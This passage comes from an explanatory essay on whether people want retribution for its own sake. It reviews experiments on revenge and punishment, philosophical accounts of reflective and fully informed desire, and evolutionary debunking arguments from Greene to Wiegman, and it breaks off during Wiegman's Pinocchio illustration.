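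Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues also tested whether victims want their standing back. In *Victims need more than power* (2022), they compared two messages a victim might receive from the offender. One restored the victim's sense of power and status, and the other showed that the offender had changed morally. Both made victims more satisfied and more willing to reconcile, but moral change had the stronger effect. So standing seems to matter to victims, but they also want other things. In practice, standing is hard to separate from the offender's understanding, because an offender who understands that he wronged someone has usually also accepted that he can't treat her that way.

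### Does revenge feel as good as people expect?

Perhaps victims want all these things only because they expect to feel better. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether revenge does make people feel better. Students played eight rounds of an investment game with three computer-simulated players. In each round, players could keep their money or put it into a pool, which grew by 40 per cent and was split equally. One simulated player urged everyone to cooperate, then stopped contributing after her first investment. She ended up with $5.59 on average, and the students with $2.51.

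The researchers analysed results from 45 students, 15 in each of three groups. One group could fine other players anonymously, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away. Fourteen of these 15 students fined the free rider, spending 51 cents on average. A second group never heard about fines, and a third imagined being able to fine people and predicted how they would feel.

The students who could punish felt worse, rating their mood at 3.52 on a seven-point scale (higher is better), against 4.79 for those who never heard about fines. Both groups thought about the free rider about equally at first, but ten minutes later the punishers were thinking about her more (4.33 against 2.67, also out of 7). The researchers argue that punishing the free rider kept the students thinking about her, and that these thoughts and their bad mood sustained each other.

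In a second study, 98 students read a description of the game and predicted their mood in each situation. In a third, 75 students played it, and some of them only saw another player fine the free rider. The table compares the predictions with how players in the two real games felt:

| Situation | Predicted mood | Actual mood, first game | Actual mood, later game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes the free rider | 2.36 | 4.79 | 4.58 |
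| The student can punish her | 4.33 | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Another player punishes her | 4.76 | not tested | 4.33 |

Students overestimated how good they would feel after punishing, but by less than a point. They were more wrong about not punishing, which they expected to leave them feeling more than two points worse than it did. They seem to have thought revenge would spare them a misery that soon passed for students who couldn't punish. The comparison is rough, because the students who made the predictions only read about the game.

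Carlsmith and colleagues' experiments also don't show how people feel when they could take revenge and decide against it, because the students in the comparison group didn't know that they could have punished anyone. People who decide against revenge might feel magnanimous, or might brood on the missed chance.

The free rider also never responded to the fine. That may be why Funk and colleagues got different results. Their participants predicted their satisfaction accurately when they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment. People who imagine revenge may picture the offender realising what he did, and so be disappointed when he stays silent. If so, Carlsmith's students were wrong more about how the free rider would respond than about what would satisfy them.

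Revenge may also bring some pleasure that a mood questionnaire misses. *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* reports two experiments that used an indirect measure of feeling. Participants who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing someone who had provoked them with a blast of noise than after punishing someone who hadn't. But they reacted most positively when they punished nobody.

### What a mistaken forecast implies

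People may take revenge to feel better even though it makes them feel worse, because an instrumental desire can rest on a false belief. A man who takes a useless tonic for his cough still wants it only as a means. The students who expected punishment to cheer them up could likewise have wanted revenge as a means to relief.

Their mistake does count against the idea that people learn to like revenge from the relief it brings. If punishing made people feel worse each time, they should learn to value it less. Carlsmith and colleagues wonder why they don't, since most people have retaliated against somebody, such as a rude driver. They suggest that people generalise from occasions when it is pleasant to see an offender get what he deserves. Another possible reason is that mood improved over the ten minutes whether or not students had punished anyone. A person who punishes and then feels better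 may credit the punishment, because she never finds out how she would have felt without it.

To find out whether people take revenge for relief, researchers need to change whether people expect revenge to bring relief. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an experiment by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001), who made participants angry and gave them a chance to retaliate. Those who believed that venting anger relieves it retaliated more harshly than those who didn't, but the difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood. This payoff-removal test shows that some of the believers' aggression was a means to feeling better, but not that all of it was, because only the extra aggression that came with the belief disappeared. In-Mind describes later studies by Gollwitzer and Bushman in which participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they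 expected it to improve their mood.

The wish to punish may also produce the expectation of relief, rather than result from it, as Butler's argument about food and stones suggests. One could check by showing people Carlsmith's results before they decide whether to punish. Those who want relief should then lose interest in punishing, while those who want something else should still want to punish even if they expect to feel worse.

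### Why want the offender to understand?

If victims want the offender to understand, they may want it for its own sake, because it will make him behave better, or because it shows that their message got through.

The psychologist Michael McCullough would probably favour the explanation that punishers want the offender to behave better. His *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) argues that revenge is for deterrence. He may be right about why revenge evolved, but an avenger need not have deterrence in mind. People do connect an offender's understanding of a punishment with reform. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, found that people expect punishment that sends a message at no cost to the offender to work as well as punishment that imposes a cost. According to Mott and Solomon (2025), people also think that different punishments send different messages, and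 that some change behaviour better than others. When offenders misunderstood which kind of punishment they had received, people based their predictions of the offenders' behaviour on what the offenders believed.

If punishers only wanted to reform the offender, though, a message should be enough. Nearly everyone who wrote to the unfair partner in Molnar and colleagues' imagined scenario could have explained the unfairness without cutting his bonus, yet 87 per cent of participants cut it. Some may have thought the partner would ignore a message that cost him nothing.

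A better test is to make reform irrelevant. Molnar and colleagues imagine an employee who is about to move to another state and can secretly lower the bonus of Bob, a colleague who took credit for her work. She will never work with him again, but she may still want him to know why he lost the money. In revenge stories, the hero often makes sure the villain learns the reason just before he dies, too late for him to improve. Molnar and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a wish to make offenders behave better can't explain why punishers care what offenders believe.

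Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) puts more weight on reform, and Funk et al. did find that victims were most satisfied when the offender had changed. But people can be pleased by a result they weren't aiming for. A change of attitude is also the best evidence that the offender understands. If he says he sees why he was fined and then steals again, his victim has reason to doubt that he ever saw it. She may care about the change because it makes his acknowledgement believable, not because it prevents more thefts.

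It is harder to tell whether victims want the understanding itself or only confirmation that the offender received their message. In Molnar and colleagues' scenario, most people who cut the partner's bonus chose to explain why, although they would get no reply. This suggests some people care about sending the message even if they never learn how it was received. Aharoni and colleagues' finding that suffering and understanding are interchangeable would also make sense if people treat both as signs that a punishment has registered with the offender.

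An experiment could test whether victims want the offender to understand what he did or want to deliver that message themselves. Victims would learn privately, from someone they trust, that the offender understood even though nobody had punished or reproached him. This should satisfy those who wanted his understanding, while those who wanted to deliver the message would still want to tell him.

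## Does endorsing a motive after reflection show that it is valued for itself?

Careful reflection is better at showing whether a person approves of a motive than whether she values it for itself, because people disown some of the things they want for their own sake and approve of many things they want only as means. For example, a victim who can't tell whether she wants a thief to suffer or to understand may learn from reflection that she approves of her wish without learning whether she has it for its own sake.

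### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) used drug addicts to show how a desire can move someone who rejects it. According to course notes from Pomona College, he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their cravings to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take drugs, so he wants to have the craving without acting on it. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

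Frankfurt describes three addicts. The unwilling addict wants his craving for the drug not to move him, but it does, and he can describe it as "a force other than his own". The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to want the drug.

All three addicts can have the same craving for the same drug, so whether they want the drug as a means to something else can't depend on whether they endorse the craving. Some addicts want the drug as a means, for example to stop withdrawal symptoms. But if the unwilling addict wants the drug for its own sake, he has an ultimate desire that he would gladly lose, as does the man who is ashamed of hoping that his former business partner fails.

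The woman who wants to go to the dentist is in the opposite position, since she endorses a wish she has only as a means. People can also endorse *having* a desire because having it is useful. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want strawberries because liking them would be a social advantage. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be glad that he hates shoplifters, because thieves avoid a man known to bear grudges. He may want nothing from a thief except the thief's suffering, but if an interviewer asks whether he stands by that wish, he will say yes because the grudge protects his stock.

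The interviewer could separate the shopkeeper's wish from his approval of it by asking whether he would keep the grudge if it no longer frightened thieves. This applies a payoff-removal test to his approval. If he would rather lose the grudge, his approval was instrumental, though the wish itself may still have been terminal.

Endorsement is better evidence of which desires a person will protect and which she will work against than of which she values for themselves. An unwilling addict may throw away his supply, while a willing addict will buy more. A victim who disowns her wish for revenge may ask someone else to decide the punishment because she doesn't trust herself to do it.

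Reflection can also reveal the beliefs behind a desire, if someone records what changed the person's mind. Suppose a woman stops wanting long prison sentences for burglars when she learns that such sentences don't prevent burglaries. She probably wanted them as a means of preventing burglary. Another woman stops wanting them after seeing what ten years in a cell are like. She may have wanted burglars to suffer for its own sake until she understood how much they would suffer. Both women give up the same desire, so their final answers alone don't show this difference.

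A person's endorsement of a motive also has causes. The Pomona notes question whether it matters if someone's first- and second-order desires agree only because of her upbringing, and why anyone should stop at the second order. A boy whose family taught him that a man must avenge insults may want revenge, approve of wanting it, and approve of that approval. Adding another level won't show that he values revenge for itself if the same upbringing shaped every level.

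### What a fully informed person would want

Endorsement might be more trustworthy if the person knew everything relevant. Several philosophers have built theories of value on that idea. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, explains that on such accounts a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, imaginatively as well as intellectually, her situation and the lives open to her. The accounts differ on how she would reach that understanding.

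Richard Brandt's procedure, described in Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), is the most detailed. Brandt calls it cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures each piece of information that could affect a particular desire, drawing on the science of the day, other facts that publicly available evidence supports, and the principles of logic. The process is "value-free" in that nobody tells her what she ought to want. Brandt proposes that a desire is rational if the person would have it after this process, and that "good" should mean whatever it would be rational to desire.

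A burglary victim might picture how the burglar came to steal, what prison would do to him, and which later burglaries his sentence would and wouldn't prevent. If her wish for him to suffer then faded, Brandt would call it irrational. If it survived, Brandt would call the burglar's suffering good in the sense he proposes.

Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact in different ways, which may affect her desires differently. A ten-year sentence can be described as a number, as a small room with a locked door, or as ten birthdays that a child spends without her father. All three descriptions are accurate. Asking for the most vivid one doesn't help much, because the victim can picture her ransacked bedroom just as vividly, and that has the opposite effect on her desires.

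*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. In Brandt's therapy, a person pictures something until a desire fades, which undoes associations learned in childhood, much as repeated exposure removes a fear. On this view, the therapy separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones, and it might also weaken desires that nobody would call irrational.

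Brandt answers that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated picturing would actually diminish it. The chapter objects that this is no restriction, since what "would" happen is already a matter of imagination. That seems too quick, because people often know what would happen in cases that never arise, such as what a glass would do if dropped. The point about conditioning is harder to answer, because a victim who pictured her burglar's cell every night might stop wanting him to suffer out of boredom with the subject.

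The chapter also argues that the result depends more on the person's earlier motives than on the therapy. Brandt thinks people who had gone through it would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code, but according to the chapter they would choose it mainly because they were already benevolent. Similarly, a stern person and a gentle one could picture the same facts about a burglar and still disagree as much as before.

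Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, summarises Peter Railton's account as the view that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. This avoids the problem that fully informed people need different things from their uninformed selves. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a library, but she could still want her uninformed self to read.

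The same feature makes the account a poor test of terminal value. An advisor might want a timid shopkeeper to desire revenge because a vengeful shopkeeper is safer, just as the strawberry hater wants to like strawberries. Railton's account also concerns what is good for a person. Retributivists don't claim the burglar's suffering is good for the victim, so an advisor looking after her interests wouldn't answer their question.

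Rosati's objection concerns authority. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Suppose a resentful man is trying to become forgiving. If his advisor has the same resentful motives and more information, the advisor may recommend a better-planned revenge. The man can reasonably ask why he should listen to someone who shares the trait he is trying to lose.

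Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. The man's advisor would then start with both the grudge and the ideal of forgiveness. This weakens Rosati's objection but leaves open how strongly each should count. The opposite worry arises if the information has changed the advisor completely, because the man might then not see himself in the advisor at all.

David Lewis argues in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009) that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to want to want it, and the ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance with it. To apply this to retribution, people would have to imagine fully both a world in which burglars suffer for what they did and one in which they don't, then ask which world they wanted to want.

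Lewis raises the question of who "we" are. If some people would still want to want the burglar's suffering and others wouldn't, no one can tell from his definition whether that suffering is a value without first deciding who counts as "we".

On all three accounts, informed people still have many instrumental desires. Someone who understood everything about measles would still want her child vaccinated, but only for the sake of the child's health. Full information can remove a desire based on a false belief, but not one based on a true belief.

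### When the order of reflection decides

An informed person has to take in the facts in some order, and a different order might leave her with different desires. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a woman's wish to see a burglar suffer has a strength of 50, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each time she vividly imagines what he did to his victim, the wish moves halfway towards 100. Each time she imagines his life and what prison will do to him, it moves halfway towards 0:

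new strength = old strength + 0.5 × (target − old strength)

If she imagines the victim first, her wish rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If she imagines the burglar first, it falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. She considers the same two things either way, but she ends up less vengeful than she began in the first case and more vengeful in the second.

Repetition doesn't solve this. If she keeps alternating between subjects, the strength of her wish swings between about 33 and 67, and its final value depends on which subject she thinks about last.

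The order wouldn't matter if she gave equal weight to everything she had imagined so far, so that the tenth image moved her only a tenth of the way. After equal numbers of images of each kind, her wish would stand at 50 in either order. Whether order matters depends partly on whether she gives later thoughts more weight than earlier ones. Brandt's procedure doesn't specify how to weigh them, and people may differ.

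Early reflection can also change what a person looks at next. If the woman first reads about prisons and becomes convinced they are cruel, she may find victims' accounts manipulative and stop reading them. Someone who started with the victims might see every account of a burglar's childhood as an excuse. Equal weighting wouldn't lead them to agree, because they would no longer be taking in the same facts.

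How much this matters depends on whether reflection determines what is valuable or only indicates it. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that ethical debate often seeks a reflective equilibrium, and that some philosophers take the first view of this state and others the second. If reflection only indicates what is valuable, two people who reach different conclusions disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken. If it determines what is valuable, what is good for each of them may depend on the order in which they happened to read things, which is hard to believe.

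### The offender whom nobody punishes

Moore's thought experiment about an offender who is secretly spared punishment is the best-known attempt to use reflection to show that retribution matters for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, set on a tropical island, is more striking, but Moore's original, which Bauer and Poama quote, is plainer. Moore starts from *State v. Chaney* (1970), in which an Alaskan court convicted a man of raping and robbing a woman whom he and a companion had picked up in a car. He then asks readers to suppose that an accident before sentencing has dampened the man's sexual and aggressive desires, that he has inherited enough money not to need to rob anyone, and that the authorities could pretend to punish him without anyone finding out.

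Moore reasons that since most people would judge on reflection that the man should be punished, even though punishment would bring none of the usual benefits, their judgment must rest on his guilt and not on those benefits. He then treats this judgment, together with similar ones about other crimes, as "good evidence for the truth of the retributive principle". He argues that the principle is the best explanation of many considered judgments about particular cases, and doesn't derive it from anything more basic.

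Sceptics can reply that people's intuitions don't stop responding to consequences just because a thought experiment rules those consequences out. A visitor on the glass floor of a tall tower may be terrified by the drop below her even though she knows the glass will hold. Her fear doesn't show that she thinks standing on glass is bad apart from the danger of falling. In the same way, readers of Moore's case may feel what they would feel about any rapist who escapes punishment, even though the case stipulates that punishing him would do no good.

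Bauer and Poama mention a similar explanation of why people pay for secret fines. People may keep caring about their reputation for being trustworthy out of inertia, even when nobody is likely to see what they do.

The reply weakens Moore's moral step. If the intuition that the man should be punished would arise whether or not punishment did any good, its presence in this case is weak evidence that punishment is good even without benefits. But the reply doesn't show that the desire for retribution is instrumental. If a reader's wish to see the man punished doesn't depend on the consequences, it doesn't rest on a belief about them. She may be following a heuristic, or she may want his suffering for its own sake, and the reply gives no way to tell which.

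Doubt about whether readers accept what a thought experiment stipulates also applies to intuitions that count against punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think it nearly always impermissible to punish the innocent, and that deterrence theories have trouble explaining why. The usual example is a sheriff who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. A defender of deterrence might say that readers can't fully believe the frame-up will stay secret. If that is a good reason to distrust the intuition about the sheriff, retributivists must accept that it is an equally good reason to distrust the one about Moore's rapist.

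People can probably set consequences aside in part. The men in Zurich who could fine untrustworthy players spent less when the fines were secret, so they gave some weight to what a fine could achieve. Researchers could test readers of Moore's case similarly by giving one group a version in which the public will find out and comparing how severely the two groups would punish. If the intuition ignored consequences completely, both groups would punish equally severely.

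The case changes more than the benefits of punishment. The judge deceives the public and the victim, and nobody condemns the offender to his face. Some philosophers, whom the encyclopedia calls communicative retributivists, hold that wrongdoers deserve censure but doubt that they also deserve hard treatment. A reader with that view could object to the secret deal without wanting the offender to suffer.

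A cleaner case would leave out the judge. Suppose the rapist escapes by boat before his trial and washes up on an uninhabited island, where he lives alone for thirty years while everyone believes he drowned. Is it better if the island is harsh or pleasant? Someone who has no preference was probably objecting to the deception or the missing censure in Moore's story. Someone who hopes it is harsh seems to want him to suffer. This case tests what people want more directly than it tests retributivism, because the encyclopedia defines retributivism as the view that punishment is good when a *legitimate punisher* imposes it.

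Moore also asks readers to imagine being the offender, such as Richard Herrin, who killed his girlfriend because she moved out of his embrace in her sleep. Moore thinks anyone who imagined having done this would feel "guilty unto death" and accept any punishment as no more than he deserved. Appealing to guilt answers the charge that retributive feelings are only envy or hostility towards others, since a person who thinks he himself deserves to suffer isn't expressing a grudge against somebody else.

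Bauer and Poama cite an answer from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who argues that people who recognise they have done something terrible suffer because of that recognition. Their guilt doesn't come from thinking they deserve to suffer. If Tadros is right, guilt is evidence that people care about the wrong they did, and the suffering is a side effect.

### Testing Moore's claims

Moore makes a claim about what most people would judge on reflection, and Bauer and Poama tested it in an online survey in January 2018. They described a man, David Chadwick, who raped a woman he had picked up at a crossroads. A head injury soon afterwards made it practically impossible for him to rape again. They also specified that his sentence wouldn't affect other potential offenders. A court gave him ten years in prison without early release. Participants read one of six accounts of his time in prison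 and then rated from 0 to 10 how far justice had been done. The table shows the average ratings from 881 people.

| How he felt in prison | Didn't apologise or try to make amends | Wrote apologies and asked to work for victims |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

People thought justice had been done more fully when Chadwick was unhappy, as Moore would expect. But ratings for a very happy prisoner and a very unhappy one differed by only about 0.56 points after allowing for his apologies, while the apologies added 1.17. Happiness and apologies together explained about 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The rest came from differences between participants that the experiment didn't vary.

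Bauer and Poama take this as evidence that suffering isn't sufficient for justice. A retributivist can answer that desert gives a sufficient reason to punish and that remorse makes a just punishment better. Bauer and Poama reply that anyone who settles for less justice than is available accepts some injustice. The retributivist's position seems stronger, because a reason can be sufficient for doing something even if something else would improve the result. Also, the experiment compared how much Chadwick minded his punishment, but he was punished in every version, and even the happy Chadwick lost ten years of freedom.

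All six versions left out deterrence and incapacitation, so the results can't show whether people would have rated the sentence differently if it had prevented crimes.

Afterwards the participants answered general questions about punishment, and the results depended heavily on the wording. When Bauer and Poama asked people to state the most important aim of punishment in their own words, 35 per cent mentioned deterrence, 32 per cent rehabilitation, 23 per cent making the offender aware of what he had done, and 12 per cent suffering. When they asked people to rank five aims, 34 per cent put deterrence first, 27 per cent reform, and 24 per cent giving offenders what they deserve, which another 24 per cent put last. When they asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if this benefits no one, 70 per cent answered above the midpoint of the scale.

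These answers do not necessarily conflict, since a person can think that offenders deserve to suffer and also that preventing crime matters more. Bauer and Poama also suggest that some people may have taken the last question to be about offenders whose punishment was already justified for other reasons. Either way, many people seem to accept that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but far fewer regard giving them the suffering they deserve as the main purpose of punishment. The participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes on the whole survey, so their answers are closer to first thoughts than to the considered judgments Moore has in mind.

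### What people say moved them

When Crockett and colleagues asked the men in their Zurich experiment about their motives, the men rated deterrence 3.06 on average on a five-point scale and retribution only 1.75. Their ratings of deterrence correlated with how they had punished, but their ratings of retribution did not. Yet the same men had paid to fine unfair players who would never learn of the fine.

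Perhaps the men had a retributive motive and didn't recognise it, or recognised it and were embarrassed to admit it. The low average is also a statistical problem, because if most of the men chose 1 or 2 for retribution, their ratings varied too little to track anything well. Or the men may have reported their motives accurately and imposed the secret fines for a reason they wouldn't have called retribution, such as a belief that cheats shouldn't keep as much money as honest players.

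The ratings record what people think moved them, not which motives they would endorse. Someone may admit to vengefulness and regret it, or deny it while thinking vengeance proper. But reflection starts from what people believe about their own motives, so if those beliefs are wrong, they may endorse or disown a motive they never had.

### Quick judgments and slow ones

The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley (2008) proposed that fast, automatic thinking produces a retributive reaction to a crime, and that slower, more effortful thinking occasionally overrides it in favour of deterrence or incapacitation. If so, people who respond on impulse might be more retributive than people who think first.

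Rehren and Zisman, in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, found the existing evidence for this model weak. In several earlier experiments, people gave harsher punishments when distracted by another task and milder ones when asked to think carefully. But these experiments measured only severity. Someone may punish harshly to deter, and someone may become milder after reflection because he decides the offender deserves less.

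The best earlier evidence, in their view, came from Aharoni and Fridlund (2012), who described a crime for which punishment would have almost none of the usual benefits, asked 47 people to recommend a sentence, and challenged them to justify it. When someone mentioned a benefit such as deterrence, the researchers reminded them that it didn't apply. Most participants still recommended punishment, although they admitted it would bring no such benefit and couldn't give another reason.

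This is close to Moore's case, with an interviewer who rules out the benefits people cite. It shows that many people's wish to punish doesn't depend on the benefits they first mention. It doesn't show that the wish is terminal, since people who act on a habit or a heuristic would also run out of reasons. Nor does it show that they wanted suffering in particular. Critics of similar experiments on harmless taboos have challenged both the method and the conclusions researchers draw from it, and Rehren and Zisman think some of those objections may apply here.

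Rehren and Zisman then ran their own preregistered experiment. British participants had to decide on a punishment for a crime, ranging from blackmail to murder. Before deciding, they chose five pieces of information from a list of twelve, one at a time, in order of priority. Four concerned what the offender deserved (such as his intentions), four concerned deterrence (such as how common the crime was), and four concerned incapacitation (such as his risk of reoffending). The first choice scored 5 points for its motive, the second 4, and so on down to 1, so each person distributed 15 points across the three motives. The researchers told about half of the participants to think carefully and take their time over every choice.

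| Motive that the information served | Average score, no special instruction | Average score, told to think carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | 9.18 | 8.86 |
| Incapacitation | 5.57 | 5.88 |
| Deterrence | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The instruction made no detectable difference to any of the scores, and it only slightly raised the average time per choice, from 27.6 to 31.6 seconds. People who took longer of their own accord weren't less interested in retribution either. The analysis included 342 people, after the researchers excluded 218 who failed a check that they had read the instructions. Including those 218 didn't change the results.

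The very low score for deterrence doesn't mean that people hardly care about it. Many facts about a crime are relevant to more than one motive for punishment. A planned crime may deserve more punishment than an impulsive one, but it may also be easier to deter, because someone who plans can take the likely sentence into account. Rehren and Zisman add that it takes more steps of reasoning to see why a crime's frequency matters to a sentence than why its harm does. People may have chosen whatever seemed most obviously relevant.

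The result is weak evidence against the idea that retribution is only a hasty first reaction, because four extra seconds allow very little reflection. Nothing in the experiment resembled Brandt's repeated picturing of facts or Lewis's full imaginative acquaintance. Participants also received no new information until they had finished choosing, so they learned nothing that might have changed their minds.

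A closer test would take weeks. Researchers could give people detailed accounts of victims, offenders, prisons and the effects of sentences, in random order, and ask before and after the reading whether Moore's offender should be punished. They would also need to record which facts changed people's minds. If those who read about the victims first still wanted him to suffer and those who read about the offenders first did not, neither group's answer could count as what people want on reflection.

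## Does explaining where retribution came from show that it is only a proxy?

Suppose someone wants to see a burglar suffer, and a biologist convinces her that people have such wishes because ancestors who hit back at cheats left more descendants. She might conclude that the burglar's suffering isn't good after all, or that she never wanted it for its own sake. Or the explanation might not bother her, just as most people aren't bothered when they learn why they like sugar.

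Debunking arguments mostly concern whether the wrongdoer's suffering is good. The argument aimed most directly at retribution even starts by assuming that the person seeking retribution does not want it for its results.

### A suspicious coincidence

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that theories of retribution are attempts to make sense of anger. Part of his evidence is an experiment that Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues published in 2002. They asked people to sentence offenders, and varied how hard each crime was to detect and how much publicity the conviction would get. Anyone punishing to deter should care about both, because it takes a harsher sentence to deter a crime that is rarely detected, and a widely publicized sentence deters more people. Neither factor made a significant difference to the sentences. The researchers then told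 people to aim for deterrence and explained how it works, but people made all the sentences harsher instead of adding severity where it would deter most. How outraged people felt predicted their sentences fairly well.

Greene thinks such emotions evolved because they are quicker and more reliable than reasoning in recurring situations, much as hunger gets people to eat without a theory of nutrition. People then make up reasons for what they feel. In his example, Alice says she likes some of her dates for their wit and others for their kindness, but a friend notices that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. The friend can suspect that Alice is rationalising without disputing that the dates she calls witty are witty. Similarly, Kant and many legal theorists have an abstract theory on which we ought to punish whether or not it does any good, and people happen to have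 emotions that incline them to do that. In *Moral tribes*, Greene says it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if the true principles of justice matched feelings that natural selection gave us to stabilise cooperation.

The philosopher Peter Singer makes a similar argument about killing. Many people think it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills one man instead of five. Greene suggests that people recoil from pushing because hand-to-hand violence is ancient. Singer argues that the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant.

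In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) sets out the form that these arguments share. The causal premise is that people hold some moral belief because of an intuition that evolution explains. The epistemic premise is that evolution doesn't track moral truth. The arguments conclude that the intuition doesn't justify the belief, just as a coin toss wouldn't justify a belief for someone who remembered choosing it that way.

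Some invented numbers show what such an argument can achieve. Suppose that, leaving her intuition aside, a woman thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. She assumes that people would be very likely to feel this if it were true (0.9) and unlikely to feel it if it were false (0.2). Her intuition then raises the probability:

probability that it is good, given the intuition = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

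If evolution would have given people the feeling either way, the 0.2 should also be 0.9, and the result falls back to 0.3. The intuition is then no evidence for or against the belief. Kahane stresses that debunking can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false.

### Where does the debunking stop?

Nearly everyone believes that pain is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains anger at cheats. Animals that didn't mind burns and broken bones would have died young. By Greene's reasoning, people would feel that pain is bad whether or not it was, so the feeling is no evidence that it is. But Greene and Singer are consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, and they can't do that without trusting some intuition about what is good.

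The philosopher Sharon Street uses this wider argument deliberately. She thinks evolution has thoroughly influenced our judgments about value. Anyone who believes in values independent of human attitudes must therefore either claim that natural selection led us to recognize those values, which she considers scientifically implausible, or accept that most of our judgments about value are probably mistaken. Street concludes that values depend on our attitudes.

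Singer replies that evolution can explain why people favour relatives and those who return favours, but not why anyone would accept an impartial concern for everybody. Kahane answers with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic might tell him that his backyard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, reasoning outwards from that concern to all of humanity doesn't restore it. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* calls the strategy unstable in both directions, because whatever protects impartial concern from debunking would protect ordinary morality too.

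### Wiegman's argument

The philosopher Isaac Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, tries to debunk retribution without debunking the badness of pain. According to *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, his argument is more viable than Greene's. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anger makes people value punishment apart from its results.
2. Anger evolved to do this because punishment had good results for those who felt it.
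3. A feeling that exists because of the results of an act can't indicate that the act has value apart from its results.
4. So the feeling that wrongdoers should suffer is no evidence that punishment is good apart from its results.

To explain the first premise, Wiegman distinguishes prospective processes, which value an action for the outcome they predict, from processes that value it in some other way. A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food is acting prospectively. As an example of the other kind, he cites an experiment in which people pointed a fake gun at someone's head and pulled the trigger. They showed more physical signs of aversion before doing this than before making nearly the same movement with a spray bottle or watching somebody else use the gun. A dislike of the victim's pain doesn't easily explain the difference, so they seem to have disliked the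 action itself. Wiegman thinks anger is also non-prospective, because it responds to what the offender did.

Some of his evidence comes from an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), which used much the same common-project game as Fudenberg and Pathak's. In the sixth round, 59 per cent of players contributed nothing when there was no punishment, while 39 per cent contributed everything when players could pay to fine each other. Players never met the same people twice, yet more than 80 per cent fined somebody at least once, and they did so as often in the last round as before. The further a free rider's contribution fell below the others', the more players fined him and the angrier they said they would be at him.

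Wiegman claims only "a pinch of evidence" from this. Free riders saw their fines, so a wish to deter could still explain some of the punishment. He also says that a possible evolutionary story is enough to show that debunking can work in principle. But we can conclude that our own intuitions are unreliable only if the story is probably true.

The second premise fits the simulations in which agents evolved to find punishment rewarding. People who felt an urge to punish, even when it was against their immediate interests, would have limited cheating.

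Researchers disagree about what punishment evolved to do. Some think it evolved mainly to close the gap with those who have more. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) notes that punitive feelings are imperfectly suited to deterrence. This disagreement need not undermine Wiegman's argument, because he thinks a feeling shaped by good results of any kind can't indicate value apart from results.

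He defends the third premise by asking what it takes for one thing to indicate another. From 1999 to 2009, the number of people who drowned in swimming pools rose and fell with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in, but nobody should use one to predict the other. For one thing to be evidence of another, one must depend on the other, or both on something else. Wiegman considers each possibility:

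- If the feeling made punishment good in itself, that goodness would depend on deterrence, since deterrence is why the feeling exists. But value apart from results can't depend on results.
- If the goodness of punishment produced the feeling, people wouldn't have the feeling unless punishment were good. The evolutionary story implies that they would.
- If something else produced both, it would have to make people angry when punishment deters and also make punishment good apart from deterrence. Wiegman sees no reason to expect anything to do both.

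A retributivist could answer that wrongdoing both makes people angry and makes punishment deserved. If so, anger would be a good guide to desert, even if it evolved for another purpose. But the intuition was supposed to settle whether wrongdoing makes punishment deserved, so the retributivist needs some other reason to believe that it does before she can use that belief to show that anger is reliable.

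### Pinocchio and the bullies

Wiegman illustrates the argument with a story in which Geppetto is building a realistic cyborg boy, Pinocchio, and wants him to be a little scrawny. Geppetto foresees that other boys will pick on Pinocchio. Pinocchio would suffer less in the long run if he always resisted, because bullies would look for easier victims, but he can't be relied on to see this in the middle of a fight. So Geppetto gives him a strong urge to resist bullies whatever the immediate consequences.

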